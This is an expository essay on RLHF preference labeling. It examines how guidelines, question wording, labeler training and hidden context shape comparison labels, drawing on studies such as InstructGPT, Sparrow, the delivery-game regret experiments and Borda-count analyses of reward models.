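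OpenAI's InstructGPT project relied on both written instructions and a good deal of personal judgment. Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The test measured how well applicants could identify and respond to sensitive prompts, and how often they agreed with the researchers on a labeling task with detailed instructions. New labelers then went through training, and the researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

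Labelers had to infer what the user who wrote the prompt wanted, and skip the prompt if this was very unclear. They also used the instructions and their own best judgment to consider whether a response was truthful and whether it might be harmful. One label could therefore combine a guess about what the user wanted, a written criterion and the labeler's own opinion.

The aims of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, for example when a user asks for something harmful. During training, the researchers put helpfulness to the user first, because any other order would have required difficult design decisions that they left to later work. In the final evaluations, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they said were what they really cared about.

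The same team of labelers worked under both the training priorities and the evaluation priorities, so the change resembles the test for guideline application. Suppose a user asks for a fake charity appeal. Response A is a convincing appeal, and Response B is a refusal. A labeler should mark A under the training priorities and B under the evaluation priorities. If she switches while her opinion of fraud stays the same, she is applying the guidelines both times. If she marks B both times, the guidelines probably didn't determine her choice.

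A reward model trained on labels that put helpfulness first would learn to score the fake appeal higher. Ouyang and colleagues describe a matching weakness in the finished models, which usually followed the user's instructions even if that could cause harm, and call it perhaps the models' greatest limitation. Putting helpfulness first may not fully explain this, since other parts of the training also encouraged the models to follow instructions.

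Labelers from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers who produced the training data. The difference is larger than the margins of error, so screening was evidently not necessary for this level of agreement. Two labelers choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so both groups were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Either the instructions did not settle which response was better in many pairs, or labelers often applied them differently.

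The researchers also found some criteria too vague to apply. At first they asked labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but they stopped because answering required too much speculation about how someone would use the response. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

### Sparrow's separate questions

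Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, collected rule judgments separately from preferences. They were training Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web for evidence, and they wrote 23 short rules for it, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." In one task, labelers picked the best of several possible replies. In another, a labeler received a single rule, tried to make the model break it in conversation, and recorded whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. They trained Sparrow on the sum of the two rewards.

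The two kinds of label rewarded different behaviour. When Glaese and colleagues trained a model on the preference reward alone, people chose its replies much more often than those of the original model, but it also broke the rules more often. Many of the people who picked the best replies had never worked on the rule task, and the researchers suggest that they may have chosen rule-breaking replies without knowing it. With only one label for "better", the researchers could not have separated what people liked from what the rules allowed.

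Asking about specific rules also improved agreement between labelers. The researchers had people judge the same conversations by the specific harm rules, one at a time, and by a single general rule against harmful statements. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.53 for whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general rule. Labelers still often disagreed about whether a model had broken a specific rule.

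The experiment also showed that people may not apply a rule even when it is in their instructions. Labelers who were trying to make the model violate the general harm rule were given all the specific harm rules, yet they seldom got it to give financial advice. Labelers who were given only the financial-advice rule succeeded much more often. Both groups were trying to provoke violations, not comparing responses, but a labeler who compares responses using a long guide could overlook a rule in the same way. Her label would then record her own judgment, even though a guideline covered the pair.

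However, specific rules can't cover everything. In at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule, labelers found harms that none of the specific rules covered.

### Working through a rule from 2025

Even with detailed guidelines, labelers may have to evaluate two texts rather than only check facts about them. For example, one rule in the guidelines that NVIDIA released with HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025 is that when a question has no definite answer, a response that addresses the uncertainty should generally win.

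Suppose a user describes his plan for a second café and asks whether it will make money. Response A says it won't, because the rent will use up the profit. Response B says it depends on how many people walk past, and suggests counting them for a week before signing the lease.

The labeler first has to decide whether the question has a definite answer. If the rent is higher than the most the café could take in sales, the answer is definitely no, and the rule doesn't apply. If the user's figures are rough guesses, the answer is probably uncertain. She then decides whether B addresses the uncertainty. She would probably say yes, because B names something unknown and a way to find out about it. If B had said only that business is hard to predict, labelers might disagree about whether that was enough.

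She also has to interpret the word "generally". B doesn't mention the rent, which may be the most important fact about the plan. If she thinks this omission is serious, she can treat the pair as an exception and mark A.

The labeler makes an evaluation at each of these steps, but each one is narrower than judging which response is better. Her fondness for blunt people doesn't need to affect any of them. Two labelers could still follow the rule faithfully and mark different responses if one considers the missing rent a serious omission and the other does not.

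The same guide's rule of preferring the shorter of two tied responses leaves much less room for judgment, since labelers can count the words. But they still have to evaluate the responses to decide whether they are tied.

Sparrow's rule against financial advice would give her a different problem. The rule allows answers to general questions about investment, but the café owner is asking about a particular business, and it is unclear whether predicting a loss counts as advice. If it does, suggesting a delay before signing a lease presumably does too. Both responses would then break the rule, and she would have to choose between them on some other basis.

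### How much room conflicting principles leave

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which either apply or don't, from principles, which people must weigh against each other. NVIDIA's rule for ties is a rule in this sense, while its guidance on uncertainty is more like a principle. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use this comparison with law to measure what they call discretion, the amount of choice a set of principles leaves to the people who apply it.

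They sort pairs of responses into three cases. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. In a conflict, different principles favour different responses. In a case of indifference, no principle favours either response. A labeler needs discretion only in cases of conflict or indifference.

The researchers applied this scheme to the harmlessness half of Anthropic's comparison data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another publicly available safety dataset. They used 21 principles from an earlier project, such as being as helpful as possible, not endorsing cruelty and protecting free speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response better satisfied each principle, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. They failed to settle a larger share than that, because labelers also have to use their own judgment when no principle favors either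 response.

In Anthropic's data, the human label contradicted the consensus on 28.9% of the pairs that had one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 14.4% for the overall label, 20.0% for the helpfulness label and 14.0% for the safety label. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary and compare the process to a kangaroo court.

That conclusion is too strong. The labelers never saw these 21 principles, and Anthropic had deliberately let them decide what "harmful" meant, so they were not disobeying instructions. A single principle can also create a consensus. If one response sounds slightly more like a person and the other 20 principles don't separate the two, the principle against a human-like identity decides the consensus. A labeler could still reasonably choose the more human-sounding response because it is clearer. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs, as the researchers acknowledge.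 Its own overall choices contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that mostly shows that its judgments were consistent with each other.

The lower rates in PKU-SafeRLHF might reflect its more detailed instructions. Its designers defined 19 categories of harm, and in the safety comparison annotators always had to rank a response that was safe in all of them above one that wasn't. But the two datasets contain different prompts and responses, so comparing their rates can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

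The results on conflicts show more about how people use their discretion. For each pair of principles, the researchers counted how often the human label agreed with one rather than the other. They then gave each principle a weight, using the logistic formula that the Bradley-Terry model applies to responses.

In Anthropic's data, the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty had the highest weights, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech had the lowest, partly because labelers were judging harm, not helpfulness. No principle took priority in every conflict. Principles can therefore leave the most important decision, how to weigh them, to whoever applies them.

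Better drafting only partly solves this problem. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles will reduce cases of indifference but probably create more conflicts. Making the principles more specific will reduce conflicts but may leave more cases uncovered.

### Recording which guideline applied

To find out whether a labeler followed the guidelines, designers could ask her which one she used. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose a strict version of this in *Let Guidelines Guide You*. Labelers see the guidelines but not the possible labels. They record which guidelines apply to each item, and the designers use a fixed table to convert those guidelines into a label.

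The researchers tried this with four people, who judged 200 sentences from news articles using 12 guidelines on what makes a sentence subjective or objective. Two labeled the sentences in the usual way. The other two recorded only which guidelines they applied, and they chose different guidelines for 115 sentences. For 66 of those, the guidelines still led to the same label. An ordinary dataset would have counted these 66 as agreement, although the two people had different reasons.

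The pair who labeled in the usual way said they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on. They looked at the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the guidelines well enough not to need them, or drifted towards their own opinions, but their labels don't show which. Experienced labelers of comparison data could well work the same way.

Recording the guideline would also make the test for guideline application easier to use. If designers later reversed the rule about uncertainty, they could look up which labels depended on it, rather than guess, and have labelers redo only those.

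The method is slow, however. People who recorded guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, while the others took 60. It is also harder to use for comparisons. Ruggeri and colleagues hide the possible labels so that people can't choose one first and then look for a guideline to support it. A labeler who compares two responses can always see which one a guideline would favour, so she could still choose first and justify her choice afterwards. Wu's swapped-choice experiment showed that people are good at such justifications. Designers could reduce the problem by asking about one rule at a time, as Sparrow's did, but they would need many more answers for each pair.

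### What people add to rules that a model can apply

If a labeler only applies a text, a language model may be able to do her job. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works this way for harmlessness. The designers write a list of principles, and an AI model uses them to criticize and revise responses and then to choose the better of two. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model uses one principle at a time and uses each one many times during training. If two principles conflict on a pair of responses, the label therefore depends on which one the model is using. The relative weight of the principles then depends partly on how often each one is used, which people may not notice when they read the list.

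More recent systems generate separate criteria for each prompt. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each prompt. Another model then judged whether a response met each criterion, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. The rubric score was the weighted average of these values. They collected no human preference labels for this.

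Suppose the rubric for the business plan gives a weight of 3 to stating a verdict, 2 to naming the main risk and 1 to addressing uncertainty. Response A states a verdict and names the risk but doesn't address uncertainty, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. Response B gives no verdict, partly names the risk for half credit and addresses uncertainty, so it scores 2/6, or 0.33. If the designers raise the weight on uncertainty from 1 to 5, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6. The ranking reverses only because the rubric changed, as one would expect from pure guideline application.

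But Weng and colleagues don't rely on the rubric alone. A model also gives each response an overall score from 0 to 10, because criteria judged separately can miss how the parts of a response work together. Small programs check exact requirements such as a word limit. When a prompt has no such requirements, the reward is

R = (s_r + α s_g) / (1 + α),

where s_r is the rubric score, s_g is the overall score divided by 10, and α is the weight on the overall score. With the original rubric and α set to 1, overall scores of 3 for A and 9 for B would give rewards of 0.57 and 0.62, so B would win despite its poor rubric score. Even a system built to make its criteria explicit thus includes a judgment with no stated criteria.

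On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the judging model scored 80.0 by itself and 85.1 with the full method, compared with 84.1 for a strong conventional reward model. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the conventional model was ahead, 92.8 to 91.1. These results suggest that explicit criteria can make a model a better judge without new human labels. Human judgment may still have played a part, since the developers of the underlying models may have trained them on human labels.

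Designers have good reason to give such work to models. If they want exactly what the guidelines imply, a labeler's own opinions are a source of error. A model can check every criterion on every response, and designers can run it again whenever they revise the guidelines. Using a model can also spare people unpleasant work. Glaese and colleagues collected less data on rules about sensitive subjects, such as insults and stereotypes, to protect their labelers. Their model, Sparrow, improved least on some of those rules, and the researchers think having less data was one reason.

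The case for keeping human labelers is strongest where the guidelines don't settle the answer. A model will still return a label there, but the label depends on how it weighs the considerations, and models weigh them differently from people. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each labeler's or model's choices agreed with them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, ordered more than a third of the pairs of principles differently from the human labels in Anthropic's data, and about a quarter differently in PKU-SafeRLHF. This doesn't show that the people were right, but designers who replace labelers with models may also change the priorities the reward model learns.

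People can also notice that a guideline is unclear or wrong. When they disagree about how to apply it, designers learn that it may need rewriting. Designers don't get this warning from a single model that applies an unclear guideline the same way every time, although they could compare several models.

When a person correctly applies a bad guideline, her label doesn't show that the guideline is bad. If she thinks the blunt response would help the founder more but marks the hedged one as instructed, the dataset records only that she marked the hedged one. A model could have produced the same label for less money. To benefit from her judgment, designers could ask her a further question, such as which response she would choose if there were no guideline. They could then look for faults in the guideline by examining the pairs on which her two answers differed.

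## How the question and the training of labelers change the answer

Designers who ask a labeler for one answer under a guideline and another without it assume that she can keep the two questions separate. Several researchers have varied what people are asked, or taught them how to answer, and measured how much the answers changed. Most of these experiments used photographs or simple games instead of responses from a language model, so their results don't apply directly to comparison labels.

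### Asking about a rule or about its features

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four invented rules to test whether it matters if labelers say that an item breaks a rule or only report the facts that the rule depends on. If a forum forbids obscene language, for example, labelers could be asked whether a comment breaks the rule or only whether it contains obscene language. The paper tested the assumption that answering yes to the second question amounts to reporting a violation.

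| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it has any of these features | Extra violations when people judged only the features |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | high skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | under 8 points |
| School meals | high sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
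| Forum comments | negative remarks about sensitive characteristics; threats; obscenity | under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments. One group of people saw the three features without the rule and said whether each was present. If someone said any feature was present, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that person. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labeled every item. The researchers recruited all 3,373 participants through Mechanical Turk.

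In all four settings, people who judged the rule found fewer violations. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the forum comments and 37.8% of the meals. The figure was 63% for the meals that people found hard to agree on. These percentages would probably be lower in a random sample, because the researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present.

Part of the gap may arise because several questions give more chances for error than one. Someone who wrongly marks an absent feature 10% of the time will mark at least one of three absent features on 27% of items, while someone with the same error rate who answers a single question about the rule will be wrong on only 10%. But that can't be the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features, people in the rule group were also less likely to mark the feature itself.

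The researchers tested some other explanations. A third group judged the features after learning the purpose, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, and their answers still differed from the rule group's. It made no significant difference whether people were asked if an item complied with the rule or if it violated it, or whether they were asked about the features first.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation can harm someone while a wrong description is only inaccurate. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the sizes of the gaps well. The gap was large for school meals, where nobody is being accused, and small for forum comments, where the commenter is. The gap may have been larger for meals because their features were more ambiguous.

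The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, treating the rule group's answers as correct. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and reported too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise, or from removing 50% to 95% of the data. The test favours the rule labels by design, and a company that wanted to count obscene comments would use the feature labels as its standard. Still, the two kinds of label are not interchangeable, even though one seems to follow logically from the other.

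These labels are yes-or-no judgments of single items. If a question about rules makes a labeler equally lenient towards both responses, she may still rank them in the same order as she would have otherwise. The wording matters more when a comparison depends on a threshold, as it did in PKU-SafeRLHF, where labelers had to rank a safe response above an unsafe one. Suppose Response A is more useful than Response B but contains a mild insult. If the form asks whether A contains insulting language, the labeler may say yes and rank B higher. If it asks whether A breaks the rule against insults, she may say no and rank A higher.

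### What people compare in two stretches of behaviour

The question can also change what a labeler compares. This is easiest to see when the labeler watches two short clips of an AI system that acts over many steps, such as a robot. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two models of how the labeler chooses between the clips.

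Under the first model, she compares the reward collected in each clip, called the partial return. If Σr is the sum of the rewards in a clip, then

P(clip 1 chosen over clip 2) = σ(Σr₁ − Σr₂),

where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Most work on learning from comparisons assumes this model.

Under the second model, she compares how far each clip falls short of the best available decisions, called its regret. Let V\*(s) be the total reward one can expect from situation s by acting as well as possible from then on. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total one can expect by first taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The regret of a clip is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps, and

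P(clip 1 chosen over clip 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

When every action has a certain result, the regret simplifies to

regret = V\*(start) − (Σr + V\*(end)).

Suppose a delivery van pays $1 for every move, earns $50 when it reaches its destination, and can pick up one $1 coin. It starts five moves from the destination, so the most it can net is $45. In one clip the van makes three moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes three moves the opposite way and picks up the coin.

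| | Direct route | Detour to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Most it can still earn afterwards | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 8 = 42 |
| Regret | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 |

The partial return model predicts that 73% of people will choose the detour, because that route earned a dollar more. The regret model predicts that more than 99% will choose the direct route.

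The partial return and regret models also predict different labels when outcomes depend on luck. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe option returns 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it has zero regret even in a clip where it loses. Judged by partial return, the losing clip is worse than the safe one. If the gamble won 9 instead of 11, it would lose 0.5 on average. Someone who always chose the clip with the higher return would still give the same labels, so designers couldn't learn from them whether to gamble. Labels based on regret would switch from favoring the gamble to favoring the safe option.

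But a labeler can follow the regret model only by recognizing good decisions, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 labels from 50 people, who had first learned what everything in a delivery game was worth in dollars. The regret model predicted their choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model was very accurate, since these losses correspond to a typical probability for the recorded answer of about 57% under the regret model and 54% under partial return.

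For single responses from a language model, most of this difference disappears. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V\*(start) cancels. If the exchange ends with the response, no further reward is possible and V\*(end) is zero. The difference in regret then equals the difference in reward, and both models reduce to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The difference returns when the conversation continues. For example, a response that only asks the founder with a business plan about his rent gives him little immediately but may lead to much better advice. A labeler could reasonably rate it low because it offers so little now, or high because of the advice that may follow.

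### Three ways to move labelers towards one model

Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge. Many of the same researchers tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to make labels fit the model that the learning algorithm assumes, instead of changing the model.

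All the experiments used grid worlds, simple maps that a vehicle crosses one square at a time. Participants learned the rewards and then compared pairs of short routes. The table shows how often their labels matched the model the researchers were aiming for, alongside the rate for a control group.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People per group | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
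| Displayed the quantity | partial return | 39 to 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the quantity | regret | 42 to 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people to use it | partial return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people to use it | regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched the task | partial return | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, then switched the task | regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
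| Reworded the question | partial return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the first experiment, the screen showed each route's partial return or its regret. The researchers didn't tell people to use the number, but the labels shifted strongly towards agreement with it. Designers couldn't show these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

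In the second experiment, each group learned to calculate one quantity, either partial return or regret, and practised applying it to pairs of routes with feedback on their choices. The partial return group was also told not to choose a route merely because the van might do better later. During labeling, that group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", while the regret group answered a similar question about the biggest possible final score. Both groups moved towards their target, although the regret group started closer because untrained people already tended to follow regret.

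Labelers often have to apply their training to tasks that nobody has solved for them. So Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the experiment, but after the training they moved people to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. The partial return training carried over to the new game, but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game exhausted people. Participants trained on regret reported more difficulty focusing (2.4 on a seven-point scale, against 1.2 for those trained on partial return) and less confidence in their calculations. The control group's labels also already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room to improve.

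Rewording the question is the simplest change and the one most like ordinary labeling. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and its labels agreed with partial return about ten points more often. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The share of its labels that matched regret was 68.7%, compared with 69.9% in the control group, while the fit to the probabilistic version of the regret model improved slightly. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers' summary lists the result as a slight shift in the intended direction.

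Even the ten-point rise is less certain than it looks, because the significance tests treat the roughly 50 labels from each person as independent observations. If two of the nine people had followed partial return perfectly and the other seven had answered like the control group, agreement would have been about 65%, almost exactly the observed rate. The wording may therefore have changed how only two people understood the task.

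A final experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. The question about decision-making again did not bring labels significantly closer to regret, and the share of labels that matched it fell from 65.9% to 61.2%. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was supposed to make people consider where the van ended up, including any luck along the way. It had no significant effect on whether they did so, but it made the labels fit the regret model significantly better. Designers therefore can't assume that labelers will understand a reworded question as intended.

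An algorithm can also learn a bad reward function from labels that fit a model well. Reward functions learned from the labels of people trained on partial return often led to poor driving, probably because most of the clips they compared had the same length. When two clips have the same length, adding $2 to the reward for every move raises both partial returns by the same amount and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. But each move then earns $1 instead of costing $1, so the van does best by driving forever without arriving. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial labels for pairs in which one route reached the destination early.

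### Testing whether the labelers' values stayed the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their preferences without changing those people's reward function, meaning the value they place on coins, moves and arrivals. This matters because a method that changed people's values would be a poor way to learn what those values are.

The paper mainly argues against one alternative explanation, that the interventions simply taught people more about the rewards. If that were the only effect, the labels should have fitted both models better. Instead, labels from people trained on partial return fitted the partial return model better than the control group's labels did, but fitted the regret model worse. Everyone whose labels were counted had also passed a test of whether they understood the game. This is good evidence that training on partial return changed what people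 compared.

The evidence for regret training is weaker. Labels from that group fitted the regret model better than the control group's labels did and fitted the partial return model at least as well, which is what better knowledge of the game would produce. The researchers also discarded the data of 9 of 19 people in the control group, mostly for poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The groups were small, but this difference suggests that learning about regret also helped people understand the task. The researchers acknowledge that better knowledge may have contributed to the result, though they expect its effect to be minor.

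Training may also change people's values rather than improve their knowledge, and labels alone can't rule this out. Suppose someone who used to choose the van's direct route now chooses the detour. She may have started comparing only the money collected in each clip. Or she may still compare whole journeys but now value the coin at more than $6, which makes the detour better by her standards. A single label would be the same either way. The first explanation is much more plausible here, because participants had just learned that a coin was worth a dollar and had no other reason to care about it. But this means the reward function was a set of prices the researchers had set and participants agreed to use for about half an hour. Those prices are much easier to keep fixed than a person's views on good business advice while she is being trained to judge it.

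After the labeling, the researchers reminded participants of the standard they had learned and asked how often they agreed with it, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained on regret averaged 6.3, while people trained on partial return averaged 4.2. The second group followed its standard on three quarters of the pairs, apparently without being convinced that the routes they chose were better. Their values probably did stay the same, so many of their labels correctly record which route had the higher score so far instead of expressing a preference.

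This need not matter in the delivery game. If people report the score so far and the algorithm is designed to interpret their labels that way, it can work backwards to the value of a coin, because everyone uses the same values. This is much harder with language models, because labelers have no set values for tact or accuracy, and a question about a response's immediate outcomes leaves them to decide what counts as an immediate outcome.

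One could test the claim about values more directly by letting people drive after the training. If those trained on partial return still drove straight to the destination but chose the detour when asked about the score so far, the training would have left their values unchanged. If they now drove to the coin, the training would have changed how they drove as well as how they answered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't run this test.

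### Labelers who know they are training an AI

A labeler's answer can change if she learns what it is for, even when the question and her training stay the same. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Participants responded to proposals from other people or from an AI. Across five studies, the researchers found that participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI routines they wanted it to have.

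Suppose someone would normally accept an offer of $2 out of $10. If she thinks an AI will learn from her answer, she may reject it to discourage unfair proposals. Designers would then be mistaken to treat her rejection as evidence of how she values $2, because it shows how she wants the AI to behave. Rejecting the offer also costs her $2, whereas a labeler who marks a response for the same reason usually gives up nothing.

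A labeler who does this may be giving her own evaluation of what the model should learn, rather than of which response is better for this user. She isn't predicting what anyone else would choose.

If people make this adjustment deliberately, designers could ask them not to, or could ask about it separately. If it is a quick reaction that follows from a norm of fairness, an instruction may have less effect. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further ultimatum game experiments on how much people deliberate when they train an AI. Whether the adjustment is deliberate or quick, telling labelers that a model will learn from their choices is part of the question they answer, even if the designers mention it only in the job advertisement.

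### Revealing a preference or replacing it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw on *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026), which treats RLHF as survey design. In this view, a comparison label is a survey measurement rather than a direct observation of a stable preference. Survey researchers expect the wording of a question to affect the answers, so they count the wording as part of the measurement.

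This approach fits the experiments well. "Which path do you prefer?" was the control question in the delivery game, and the researchers chose it to reduce their influence on the answers. But it is still a particular question, and about 70% of the answers to it matched regret. The people asked about immediate outcomes may have answered a narrower question correctly, rather than giving a distorted answer to the control question.

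A new question can help a labeler report her preference more accurately, or it can lead her to report something else. One way to tell which has happened is to check whether she has to ignore anything she considers relevant in order to answer. "Which response would you still think better after checking the figures?" makes her consider whether the figures are right, which she probably cares about already. If her label changes, the new one is likely to be closer to her own evaluation. To answer "Which response will the founder enjoy more right now?", she has to ignore next year, when he may have lost his savings. If she changes her label in response to that question, designers have learned what she thinks he will enjoy.

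By this standard, training people to use the score so far replaced their preference, because they were told to ignore where the van was heading. Training them on regret is closer to helping them express their preference. Untrained people already leaned toward judging by regret, and people trained on it said they nearly always agreed with the result. Their agreement isn't conclusive, because the researchers had just taught them that regret was the correct standard, and they might have agreed out of politeness or because the lesson persuaded them. Politeness can't have been very strong, because people trained on partial return had the same kind of lesson and were much less willing to agree. Persuasion is harder to rule out, but a persuaded labeler would still be giving her own evaluation.

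It is sometimes right to ask labelers about something other than their preference. A designer who wants to know which response contains more errors, for example, should ask about errors. But it is a mistake to treat the answers to one question as answers to another. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who produces a dataset disclose the exact prompts that labelers saw, so that others can check whether the labels suit a new purpose.

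Designers could also give each of two wordings to a random half of their labelers and see how many labels change. This would identify the pairs on which the wording matters, though it wouldn't show which wording is better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting several datasets, each for a different model of what people compare. For example, labels about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and labels about decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm can use both facts if the designers record which question they asked for each label.

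## What a reward model learns when labels of different kinds are mixed

Designers rarely store the question people were asked for each label, and people can answer the same question in different ways. A dataset can therefore mix all four kinds of label, and the reward model fits one set of scores to them.

### The same opinions under two sets of instructions

Suppose a large team labels the business-plan pair, in which Response A is blunt and Response B is warmer and hedged. The guidelines favour hedging, and most labelers expect their peers to like warmth. The figures in this table are invented.

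| Kind of label | How often it goes to A | Share of labels, old instructions | Share of labels, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| own evaluation | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| prediction of others' judgments | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| guideline application | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| forced choice | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Under the old instructions, A wins 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 39% of the labels. The best-fitting score gap between A and B is ln(0.39/0.61), or about −0.45, so the reward model ranks B higher. If the labels had recorded only the labellers' own evaluations, the gap would have been +1.39 in favour of A.

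The designers then tell labelers to answer for themselves and to consult the guidelines only about dangerous content. Assume the people who switch to reporting their own view also prefer A four times in five. A now wins 69.5% of the labels and the gap is about +0.82, so the ranking has reversed even though no labeler has changed her mind about either response.

Later training can magnify this difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an ideal case. Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Here r is the response's score, and β is larger when designers penalize drift from the starting model less. Suppose the language model starts out producing A and B equally often, and β is 5. After training, it produces B rather than A about 90% of the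 time with the old labels, and A rather than B about 98% of the time with the new ones.

The predictions and guideline applications reversed the ranking because nearly all of them favoured B. The forced choices did not cause the reversal, since without them A would still have won only 38% of the old labels.

### Why designers can't sort the labels afterwards

Designers who see only the labels know that A won 39% of them. The figure would be the same if every labeler reported their own evaluation and 39% preferred A, or if 78% flipped a coin and the other 22% followed the guideline and chose B. The calculation above has seven unknowns (four rates and three shares, since the fourth share follows from the others), but the labels provide only one equation. More labels on the same pair would make the 39% estimate more precise but wouldn't add an equation.

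Labels on many different pairs can help if designers assume some structure. *MiCRo* (2025) treats each label as coming from one of several subpopulations, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, and lets the mix depend on the prompt. Such a model might separate labels that favor hedging from labels that don't, but designers couldn't tell from it whether the first group came from people who like hedging or from people following a rule.

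### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this problem in general form. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity, a passing error of judgment, or the criterion she was using. They write the value of response a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. For any one z, the labeler chooses the response with the higher value, but the dataset shows only the average of these choices over all values of z.

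They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Here it means the average share of comparisons that a response wins:

Borda(a) = average over all responses b of P(a chosen over b).

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the best-fitting scores put the responses in the same order as their observed win rates. At the best fit, changing any single score would not reduce the loss. This is true only if the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the observed one. Because all the responses face the same competition, a response with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher observed one. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to Ernst Zermelo.

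The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so the Borda count approximates what real reward models learn.

With two responses, the Borda winner is the one that most labels favour. With three, a different response can win. Suppose Response C says only that business is hard to predict, and 55% of the labels are the labellers' own evaluations, which rank A above B and B above C. The other 45% apply the guideline in favour of hedging and rank B above C and C above A.

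| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% |

A beats each of the others head-to-head, but B has the higher average. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, so the model predicts that 63% of labels will favour B over A, but 55% favour A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the rubric a labeler used as one kind of hidden context and notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other.

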